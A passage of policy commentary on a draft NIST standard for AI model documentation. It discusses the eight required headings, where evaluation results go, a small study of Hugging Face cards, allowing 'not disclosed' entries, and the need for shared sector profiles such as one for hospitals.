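The argument about galaxies is convincing for detailed entries such as privacy policies, but weaker for the eight top-level fields. Every model has a design and some kind of training, and every developer can at least say whether it tested the model. Even a student with a small project could write a short answer under each heading without much work.

The placement rules are more valuable than the critic allows. If every company put its test results under "Evaluation", readers would know where to look, and tools such as the one Erfan and colleagues used would be less likely to miss results that developers write as ordinary prose.

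It is less clear that better headings would lead more people to use a model. Bajcsy and Keyrouz compared Hugging Face cards with the templates in NIST's outline. In a sample of 16 cards, they saw no relationship between how elaborate the headings were and how often people had downloaded the model. The sample was tiny and they judged it by eye, so the result doesn't settle the question. Headings also can't make two test results comparable if the companies tested their models under different conditions.

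NIST could easily improve the core template by requiring all eight headings and accepting "not disclosed", "not known" or "not applicable" as answers. Readers would then know why information was missing, which the draft doesn't require companies to explain. Read strictly, the draft might even forbid these answers, because a field has to contain information that matches its description, and "not disclosed" arguably doesn't. Until NIST or SC 42 changes that rule, a profile could add a field that lists what the company has left out and why.

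The standard's value will therefore depend mostly on profiles that nobody has written yet. Hospitals could compare products more easily than they can now if they agree on one demanding profile, but buyers will be as confused as before if every hospital group and software company writes its own, even though all the documentation would follow the same standard. Someone would need to keep a list of profiles and encourage people to share them. The draft doesn't give anyone that job, and NIST doesn't expect to maintain the document after handing it over.
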